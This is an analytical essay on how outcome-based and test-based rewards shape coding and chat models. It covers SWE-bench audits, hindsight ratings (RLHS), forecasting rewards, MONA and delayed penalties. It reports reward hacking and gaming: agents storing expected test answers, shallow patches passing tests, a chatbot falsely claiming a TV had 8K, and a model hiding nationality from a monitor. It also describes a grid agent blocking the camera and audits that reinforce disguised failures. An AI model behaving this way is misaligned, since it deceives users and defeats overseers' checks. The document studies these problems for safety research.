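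Similar errors occur in training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked patches from a collection that developers had used to train a coding model. They had kept each patch because it passed its task's tests. Of the 873 patches he ran alongside the known fix, 19.4% behaved differently from the fix on a case the issue described. A language model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. One wrong patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Another checked for the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table, which suggests that the agent had learned something about the tests.

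These studies test whether a patch behaves correctly, but a user may need more than that. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large software projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found none that the projects could have adopted without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one lacked some of the core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch.

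That was a small sample, and METR's own staff did the reviews. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which were which. Nearly all the AI patches had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had adopted them all. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

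Some patches were rejected because they did not resolve the issue or broke other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so some of the rejected patches may still have met the real need. That depends partly on who needs the code. A shop owner who wants one correct report may not care about style, but a maintainer who will have to change the code for years does, and may reasonably consider an untidy patch shallow.

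The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after comments from a maintainer. METR therefore does not claim that this was the best the models could do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may produce tidier patches.

Taking reward from a model whenever a maintainer rejected its patch would be a crude penalty, because the same rule would have penalized about a third of the human patches that the projects had accepted.

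### Tests that reject correct work

Hidden tests also produce false blame. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found faults in the tests or the description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

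In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

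OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other problems has such a fault, the rate for the whole benchmark is about 16%, or 82 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

METR's maintainers found less false blame. They reviewed rejected patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. But they also judged style, which OpenAI's engineers did not, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a false-blame rate of 16%.

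OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

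That figure also includes tests with the opposite fault, which are too weak to reject an incomplete fix. The engineers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the pipeline classified it as such in 4.1%. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the broken tasks these models passed must have made up at least a tenth of the whole set. Weak tests could explain many of those passes. The rest would have required a correct guess at an unstated requirement or prior knowledge of it.

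Hiding tests during training can lose its benefit if the tests reject good work. In the earlier example, the full output earned a reward of 0.75 and the shallow one about 0.50. If the held-out tests wrongly reject more than about 32% of full outputs, but reject shallow ones no more often than before, the shallow output again earns the higher reward.

A faulty test may instead reject every attempt at a task, which leaves only the deduction for length to tell the attempts apart.

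Impossible requirements may also encourage cheating. EvilGenie included nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. Each of the three agents stored the expected answers for two to four of these problems, but for at most three of the 145 clear ones. The difference is large, though nine problems are too few to give a precise rate.

### How the reward leaks the tests

A model in training can learn what a hidden test requires without seeing the test, because its reward depends on whether its answer passes. Suppose hundreds of attempts at the task with the unstated function name fail, but one passes because it happens to call its function "get_annotation". The training update then makes that name more likely. After enough rounds, the model may use the name every time, although the request doesn't specify it.

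Repeated grading also weakens the tests. The 45% chance of catching the shallow sales report applies to one program and one random choice of five kinds of record. In training, the five kinds usually stay the same while the model produces many programs. If each shallow program drops two kinds at random, the chance that at least one of eight passes the tests is 99.8%. The update reinforces the program that passes, and it will pass again next time because the tests have not changed. A full program among the eight earns the same point, minus the deduction for its extra length.

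Tests used only for measurement can leak as well, though more slowly. If developers train ten versions of a model and release the one with the best held-out score, they favour the version whose faults the test happens to miss. The compiler made of stored answers was selected in a similar way, except that software chose it by its visible score. The more decisions developers base on a held-out test, the less they can learn from it about faults it doesn't cover.

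Solutions can also leak through publication. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their fixes can appear in the text models first learn from. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled the option from the project's release notes in its reasoning.

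Agents have also looked for hidden answers while working. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the original human patch online.

### New and generated tests

Developers can reply that they are free to change the tests. If the tester draws five of the 20 kinds of record at random each time, a shallow program that drops any two kinds passes only 55% of the time, and a full program passes more often.

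*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applies this idea to whole tasks by continually adding recent issues. The same agents scored much lower on the new tasks than on the original SWE-bench, and the best solved only 19.25%. The new tasks may be harder, but one comparison suggests that familiarity helped. The best agent solved 22.96% of the new tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. New tasks stop models from recalling old answers, but they don't make the tests more thorough, because developers still wrote those tests to check one particular fix.

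To make tests stronger, a person or model has to look for what the existing ones miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does this in two ways. It finds code that a patch affects but no test runs, and generates tests for that code. It also produces plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them.

Generated tests are often wrong. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong fixes, the correct fix also failed 61.9% of them. Used as a reward without further checks, such tests would have penalized many correct fixes. The remedy is to run each new test on the correct fix first and discard the test if the fix fails it. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

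The safeguard requires a correct fix for comparison. Training tasks built from old issues have one, but the shop owner's new request does not. Even when a correct fix exists, a test based on it may wrongly require its incidental details, as the test for "get_annotation" did.

Repairing tests by hand is slow and still leaves gaps. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. He then asked a model to write wrong patches that would pass the repaired tests, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. His experiment did not measure how often a model would write such a patch without being asked.

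Tests also have to improve as models do. On 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the same audit, Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Both models saw the tests they had to pass and part of the correct fix, and a model without this information would probably have lower rates. But during training, a model gets many attempts at the same hidden tests, and the reward shows which attempts passed.

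It is less clear how much the trained model improves when the tests are better. Rajan cites one project that strengthened its training tests and reported gains. He also cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems, in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points. Short problems leave little room for undertreatment, so the second result may not apply to a task like the sales report, where the owner might notice the missing refunds only when comparing the report with the money in the bank.

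## Does judging an AI model's work by its later outcome help?

A shop owner can rate the assistant's repair better after comparing the sales report with the money in the bank. On the day the repair arrives, the owner has seen that the program no longer crashes and has read the assistant's message that the date problem is fixed, and must predict from these whether the figures will be right. The assistant produced both pieces of evidence, so training on these early ratings can reward it either for better repairs or for making owners more hopeful.

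A rating given after the outcome is less open to this influence, because the refunds are still missing from the report however confident the assistant's message was. But if the assistant has told the owner that refunds take two months to appear, the owner may still be satisfied after one month without them.

### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on the two kinds of rating. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a judge sees a simulated outcome before rating the output, so nobody has to experience a real one.

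They define the user's utility as

*U* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ measures how well things go for the user in period *t* after the conversation, and *γ* is a discount factor below 1. A rater can estimate this utility in two ways:

foresight value = expected *U* if the world is as the user believes after the conversation;

hindsight value = expected *U* if the world is as a world model predicts.

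A world model predicts the consequences of actions, and here it is another language model. In both cases the user makes the same decision, influenced by what the AI model said, and only the source of the consequences differs.

Suppose a customer buys a television that is worth 1 if it has 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and −1 if it does not. A chatbot has made the customer 90% sure that it does, but the true chance is 20%. Using the customer's belief, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Using the true chance, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A more persuasive chatbot could raise the foresight value to 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.6.

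The world model can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do less harm because they do not depend on what the chatbot says, provided developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. But a consistent error could still misdirect training. If the world model treated every television with an unlisted resolution as 8K, the chatbot would be rewarded for recommending those televisions.

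Liang and colleagues also prove that the judge gets closer to the user's full utility when it sees more of the outcome. If the judge sees *N* periods, and each period is worth between 0 and 1, the error in comparing two models is at most *γ*^(*N*+1)/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* at 0.9, that limit is 9 for *N* = 0, 3.1 for *N* = 10 and 0.05 for *N* = 50. The limit shrinks because the formula gives less weight to later consequences, so it gives little assurance to a user who cares about later consequences as much as early ones.

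### The 8K television

The experiments covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Every customer had a requirement and a choice of three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them.

A customer who chose nothing had a utility of 0, and one whose choice missed the requirement had −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. In one case the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution:

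| Option | Price | Resolution | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it is not 8K |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot said that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest suitable option. The customer bought it and, at that moment, seemed to have everything they had asked for at the lowest price. After training on hindsight ratings, the chatbot recommended C. In another case, where no television was known to be suitable, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two were, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none was.

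Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and served as the judge and world model. For each setting, it compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples. The customer learned about only the chosen product under partial hindsight, and about all the products under full hindsight, which the researchers call oracle hindsight.

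The shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Online, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Offline, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

In online training, the model keeps producing new answers for a reward model to score, while offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum. With full hindsight, satisfaction was also consistent with utility. The restaurant and course settings showed the same contrast between immediate and hindsight ratings.

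Online training still gave a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, so the benefit did not depend on a much stronger world model.

#### What people noticed

In another experiment, 200 people shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B across ten scenarios. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

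| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one served them much worse. A developer with only those ratings could not have told which chatbot to release.

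Hindsight did not correct every fault. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, which worked, and got a utility of 0.81. As with overtreatment in a garage, a customer who learns only about the dishwasher they bought has no reason to complain about the cheaper one they missed.

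Results in these settings were also unusually easy to judge, because the customer knew the requirement from the start and a table of features showed whether a product met it. A simulator for the sales report would leave out undated refunds if its developers did not know about them, which is the same gap that held-out tests have.

A language model did most of the judging. Its preferences matched the majority's in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time, but ten similar shopping scenarios are weak evidence of how well it would judge other work. In the main human study, participants shopped to meet requirements that the researchers had assigned. Both trained models were small, and a more capable one might find ways to please a judge even after the judge has seen the outcome.

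### Rewards from real events

Forecasting avoids the need for a simulated outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The model read each question with news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability *p*. Its reward was

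−(*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average of (*p* − *y*)² is the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for one of 100%. The honest answer therefore earns the most, and a persuasive explanation cannot improve this score.

The events were already over, so training did not have to wait for their outcomes. Turtel and colleagues gave the model the questions in time order and used each one only once, because a model that saw the same questions again learned the answers instead of how to forecast. Every test question had a forecast date after the last training question had resolved.

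On 1,265 test questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best model scored 0.190, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and market prices scored 0.151. Training on outcomes improved the model's forecasts, but they remained less accurate than market prices. In a simulation where the model bet on every question at market prices, it still made $52 on an outlay of $433, almost entirely on questions where the market was unsure.

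Training could still go wrong when the outcome was measured accurately. One version of the training update took the difference between each attempt's score and the average, then divided it by the spread of the scores, which shrank the heavy penalty for being confidently wrong. The model trained this way made 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then added penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations, so part of the reward again came from checking the answer at delivery.

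Later projects extend the method. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-as-Label* that training on resolved events improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence, so the reward also shapes how it searches. Their model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is tiny, and by the usual definition of the score, answering 50% every time would earn 0.25, slightly better than either model. The result suggests that a cheap model can match an expensive one on hard questions, but it is weaker evidence that either forecasts them well.

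Training on old questions also involves no wait for the outcome, whereas a garage's customer has to wait. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live alternative, in which a model forecasts future events and its reward depends on what happens.

Forecasting suits this kind of training because users need accurate probabilities, accuracy is easy to score, and forecasts seldom change the events they predict. A coding assistant's work is harder to score, and it changes the program that people later use to judge it.

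### What users do next

Some developers use their users' behaviour as the outcome. The clearest account is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company that makes the code editor Cursor. It describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version of its coding model, Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again.

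In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are modest gains on measures close to what the user wants. Jackson and colleagues do not report how long an edit had to stay, but they say feedback usually arrived in under an hour. A program that drops undated refunds would probably still be in place after an hour, with no complaint from the shop owner.

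Other developers measure similar behaviour. Cursor trains its Tab feature, which suggests code as the user types, with rewards based on whether the user accepts a suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% rise in characters that users of its coding tool accepted and kept. Checking what users keep happens later than checking what they accept, but GitHub presents this as a measure of quality, not a training reward.

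A user's next message can also serve as the outcome. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets something else and complains. The method compares how likely each word of the original answer was before and after the model reads the complaint, and treats the words that became less likely as mistakes.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) judges an agent's action by either the user's reply or the result of a tool, such as a program the agent has just run. Its grader is instructed to treat a result without errors as a general sign that the action was appropriate. A program that avoids errors by skipping every unreadable sales record would meet that standard.

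These rewards differ mainly in what they count as success and how long they wait:

| Source of the reward | What counts as success | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated purchase | The judge prefers the service after seeing the outcome | None, because a model simulates the outcome |
| Old forecasting questions | The probability was close to what happened | None, because the event is over |
| Live forecasting questions | The same | Until the event is decided |
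| Composer's edits | Users respond well | Usually under an hour |
| Next message or tool result | No complaint or error | One turn |

Only the forecasting rewards are based on an outcome that is both real and complete. The rewards from users are based on real outcomes measured early, so they detect undertreatment only if it causes problems quickly.

### What a longer wait costs

Suppose the owner discovers the missing refunds after 90 days. At one new version every five hours, Composer's developers could have released 432 by then, and the owner would be complaining about the work of a model that nobody uses any more.

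Old results are also harder to learn from because the usual calculation works only on outputs from the current version of the model. Cursor gives this as the reason it releases new versions of Tab quickly. Developers can correct for an output's age by weighting it by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that working systems record these probabilities for this purpose.

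If the new assistant repairs the dates in 80% of attempts and the old one did so in 20%, each old repair counts four times. If the old rate was only 1%, each repair counts 80 times, and one lucky case can dominate the update. The correction also cannot estimate the outcomes of a kind of output that the old assistant never produced.

A late result rarely identifies which step caused it. An agent may read 20 files, change three and run ten commands, and the owner may find an error months later. Penalising every step would discourage careful reading along with the faulty change. *RELACE* (2026) proposes a way to divide the credit. After a task ends, the method gives the final result to an unchanged copy of the model and recalculates the probability of each action the agent took. It estimates each action's contribution by comparing this probability with the one calculated without the result.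 The estimate still depends on how well the model captures cause and effect, so a step whose importance it does not capture may get the wrong share of credit.

Outcomes depend on the user as well. An owner may delete a sound program because the shop has changed its till, or keep a faulty one because nobody checks it. As with penalty windows for garages, waiting reveals more bad work but also lets in more unrelated events. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which an output earns 1 if the program is still in use and a full repair loses 0.05 for its length:

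| Time of check | Shallow programs still in use | Full programs still in use | Reward for shallow | Reward for full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 95% | 97% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Three months | 40% | 75% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Three years | 10% | 12% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Only the check after three months favours the full repair. After an hour, few owners have noticed the fault, and after three years, most have replaced their programs for other reasons.

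Developers who cannot wait for the later result use a proxy, an early measure that usually correlates with it. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) covers systems that choose what to show users, where satisfaction becomes visible only after days or weeks, so it checks designs against proxy signals in past records before testing them on live users. A proxy that predicts satisfaction in old records may stop doing so once training rewards it, because the model can learn to raise the proxy without raising satisfaction. The proxy then has the same weakness as any other visible check, and the live test has to detect whether satisfaction actually improved.

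### Rewarding influence over the result

The main objection to outcome rewards is that, when an agent takes several steps and a late result determines the reward for the early ones, training favours any early step that improves the measured result, including one that makes the measurement less accurate. An assistant that repairs the sales report and also writes the program that checks it against the bank's records could get a higher reward by writing a lenient check.

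Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to withhold the later reward from the earlier steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise

reward now + discounted rewards from all later steps,

whereas MONA maximises

reward now + an overseer's approval of the step.

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later, so the agent can still learn to plan. But it learns only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance, and it is not rewarded for later results that the overseer did not foresee.

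#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose the reward is 1 for either broad or narrow tests, and the program then adds 0.6 with broad tests or 1 with narrow ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.6 and 2, so it favours narrow tests. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so it does not favour narrow tests.

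Under ordinary training, the model wrote tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward but better programs. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the experiment less like normal training.

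The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

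With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but raised doubts about the same figures when the teacher was English, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

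In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that could plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference with the public code.

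#### Do the results contradict hindsight ratings?

Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of approval that resembles hindsight simulation. In the loan task, they let an unchanged copy of the model make the decision after each rewrite and used the result as the approval. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. They cite this as a concrete way Liang and colleagues' approach could fail, and recommend basing approval on predictions instead of observed or simulated outcomes.

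The two sets of results are compatible because the outcomes measured different things. In the loan task, the later reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which the instructions forbade, so a more accurate view of that reward led the model further from what the researchers wanted. In the television task, the later result showed whether the customer got 8K resolution, which was the customer's real need. Hindsight ratings help when the later measure is close to the real need and can do harm when it is not.

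MONA would not have fixed the television example, because the false claim that B had 8K resolution took a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not prevent cheating within one step. A program that stores the expected answers is another example of cheating within one step.

MONA also makes the reward depend on the overseer's forecast again. An overseer who does not know about undated refunds may approve a change that skips unreadable records, and if the owner discovers the problem months later, the reward for that change cannot be lowered. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still gains by making the overseer expect a good result. They would accept this to remove the incentive to manipulate later measurements, because they think single-step cheating is easier to detect.

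A model trained with MONA may not learn to do good work that its overseer does not understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to improve their monitoring first. They intended MONA for more capable systems, whose cheating people may be unable to detect.

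In an essay quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that when experts judge an action in advance, an agent cannot discover strategies better than the experts can recognise. They prefer rewards based on the action's consequences, such as a user's report of whether a cake tasted good.

Jackson and colleagues add that real users make cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score. Users who need working code complain, and the developers can then correct the reward. They had to do this when Composer began to avoid risky edits, which they noticed because the number of edits fell. The argument is strongest for faults that users or developers notice soon. Someone who eats the cake can report a bad taste the same evening, but the owner of the sales report may never connect a year-end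 shortfall with a repair made in March.

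## What does a model learn when it is penalised for failures found later?

Suppose the owner of the sales report does trace the missing refunds to the March repair, and in June reports the failure to the company that trained the assistant. The company can then penalise that repair. What the model learns from the penalty depends on how the company uses it in training and on what the model could have done instead.

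### From a complaint to an update

The company first has to find the owner's original request, the code the assistant wrote and the probability that the March version of the model assigned to each word of that code. A grader then corrects the score. The repair earned 1 in March because the program stopped crashing, and a penalty of 3 brings it to −2. An update then makes the model less likely to write that repair in response to that request.

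However, the update changes the June model, which may no longer behave like the March one. *GIPO* (2026) calls this policy lag. The usual correction is the weighting described for late outcome ratings. If the March model skipped unreadable records in 80% of its attempts and the June model does so in 20%, the penalty counts a quarter as much.

Without a correction, old penalties can do more damage than old rewards. A reward changes the parameters less as an output's probability approaches 1, but repeated penalties can keep changing them to make an unlikely output even less likely. A stored failure also stays in the data after the model stops producing it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns about penalised outputs in particular. In its tests on school mathematics problems, naive training substantially reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy as the data drifted further from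 the model's current behaviour.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much accuracy a one-billion-parameter model lost when trained on data up to 32 updates old. With fresh data, the model solved 52.6% of the test problems. It solved 48% to 49% when training ignored the age of the data, and 46% to 48% when training used unlimited correction weights. Limiting the weights removed any measurable loss.

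In the standard version, with a limit of 20%, the update stops lowering a penalised word's probability once it has fallen more than 20% since the model wrote the word. A late penalty may therefore have no effect. This is harmless if the June model has learned to repair the dates, but not if it has learned to use differently worded code to skip the records.

A lag of 32 updates is also short, given that Cursor's Composer could go through hundreds of releases before an owner noticed missing refunds. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) notes that a large lag can make corrections unstable, and studies training without the weights.

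The company can avoid the lag by turning the complaint into a new training task. It gives the June model the owner's original request, collects eight new attempts and grades them with a test that includes an undated refund. The penalty then applies to what the model does now, although the test covers only the fault the owner found.

### Why this is not a threat

When a court fines one garage for adding oil to a car with a broken engine, every other garage has a reason to change. Their mechanics can work out that they would also be fined for doing the same, or for patching a gearbox instead of replacing it.

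A training update makes the penalised output less likely without any reasoning about why it failed. Its effect on other outputs depends on how the model's parameters happen to connect them to that one. The model might stop skipping records in sales reports but keep skipping them in payroll programs. It might also start refusing requests it could have handled well.

Developers can still tell a model about a penalty in the prompt. Researchers have tested whether models respond to being told and, as a separate question, whether training updates change their behaviour.

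### When every attempt fails

Suppose all eight fresh attempts at the sales report skip the bad records. They all fail the new test and score −2. Each score equals the average, so the update doesn't reinforce any of them over the others. The same would happen with a penalty of 3,000.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this result for GRPO, a common update method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. The grader has correctly identified eight failures, but the model learns nothing from them. Ordinary measures of training, such as loss curves and accuracy, look stable and do not reveal the problem.

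The model may still change slightly. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a pull towards an earlier reference model, and that this pull remains when the reward signal is zero. It moves the model back towards its earlier behaviour, which may not include repairing dates.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training runs at several points and found a correlation of −0.86 between model performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. Some of this correlation is expected because weaker models fail more often, so it does not show how much the missing signal reduces performance.

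One remedy is to score each attempt against a fixed standard. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) scores a correct output as +1 and a wrong one as −1, whatever the rest of the group does. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they all become less likely, and the probability they lose shifts to other outputs. The paper includes a proof that, on average, the update raises the chance that at least one attempt in a future group succeeds.

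The proof assumes the model already has some chance of success. If it repairs the dates in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no repair, and a fixed standard lets the model learn from those groups. In any single group, though, the probability taken from penalised attempts may shift to another way of dropping refunds. If the model never repairs the dates, it learns from the penalty only what to avoid.

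*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another remedy, DAPO, which discards groups of attempts with identical scores and samples others. Each update then has differences to learn from, but the model has to generate more attempts. DAPO does not help with a task on which every attempt undertreats. If all eight attempts at the sales report fail, DAPO discards the group and the model learns nothing from it. To teach the full repair, the company would have to supply an example of one, or hints that make one more likely.

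### Three things a penalty can teach

When attempts differ, a penalty can favour doing the full work, refusing, or failing in a way that is harder to find. Which of these it favours depends on what the model can do and what the audit can detect.

The earlier example of audits illustrates this. A shallow output earned 0.90 on average and a full one 0.75, and audits penalised 6% of shallow outputs and 0.5% of full ones. Now add an output that is just as shallow but disguised, so that audits catch it half as often, and a refusal that earns nothing:

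| Output | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Shallow | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Shallow and disguised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 3 is enough to make the full output score higher than the ordinary shallow one, but the disguised output scores highest. At a penalty of 10, training favours the full output if the model can produce it. A model that cannot do the full work still scores higher with the disguised output than by refusing, even at a penalty of 20.

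Comparing attempts within a group can directly reinforce disguised misconduct. *CoRPO* (2025) shows that a failed output gains probability whenever it scores above its group's average. Suppose all eight attempts drop the refunds and an audit catches six. The six score −2 and the other two keep their 1, so the average is −1.25 and the update reinforces the two undetected failures. If they escaped by luck, the effect should cancel out over many groups. But if they escaped because they moved the refunds to a category the audit did not examine, the model learns to do that, and the penalty can make misconduct less visible instead of less common.

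### When declining pays

In the standard model of the repair shop, an expert who diagnoses a customer must also treat him, so he cannot refuse the job. In the four-cell payoff table, an unsolved problem is worth nothing to the driver, whether the mechanic sent him away or sold him useless oil. In practice, though, a driver the garage turns away knows that his car is still broken and can try another.

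Most tests of language models ignore this difference too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, score an answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model then always does at least as well by guessing as by abstaining, so a coding agent always has a reason to submit a patch.

They propose a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

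*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is above 0 when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake, and the later journal version gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with a 90% chance would gain 0.6.

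*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule but multiplies every score by 1 − *t*, so at a threshold of *t* = 0.85 a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85. According to the paper, the rule gives an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of success.

The rule also assumes that the grader finds every error. Suppose an error loses 3 points if somebody finds it but gains 1 point, like a correct answer, if nobody does. If half of errors are found, an error loses 1 point on average, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. If only a quarter are found, an error loses nothing on average, so the model never scores better by declining. A developer who wants a coding agent to admit doubt about faults that surface late therefore needs a larger penalty than the formula gives.

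### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

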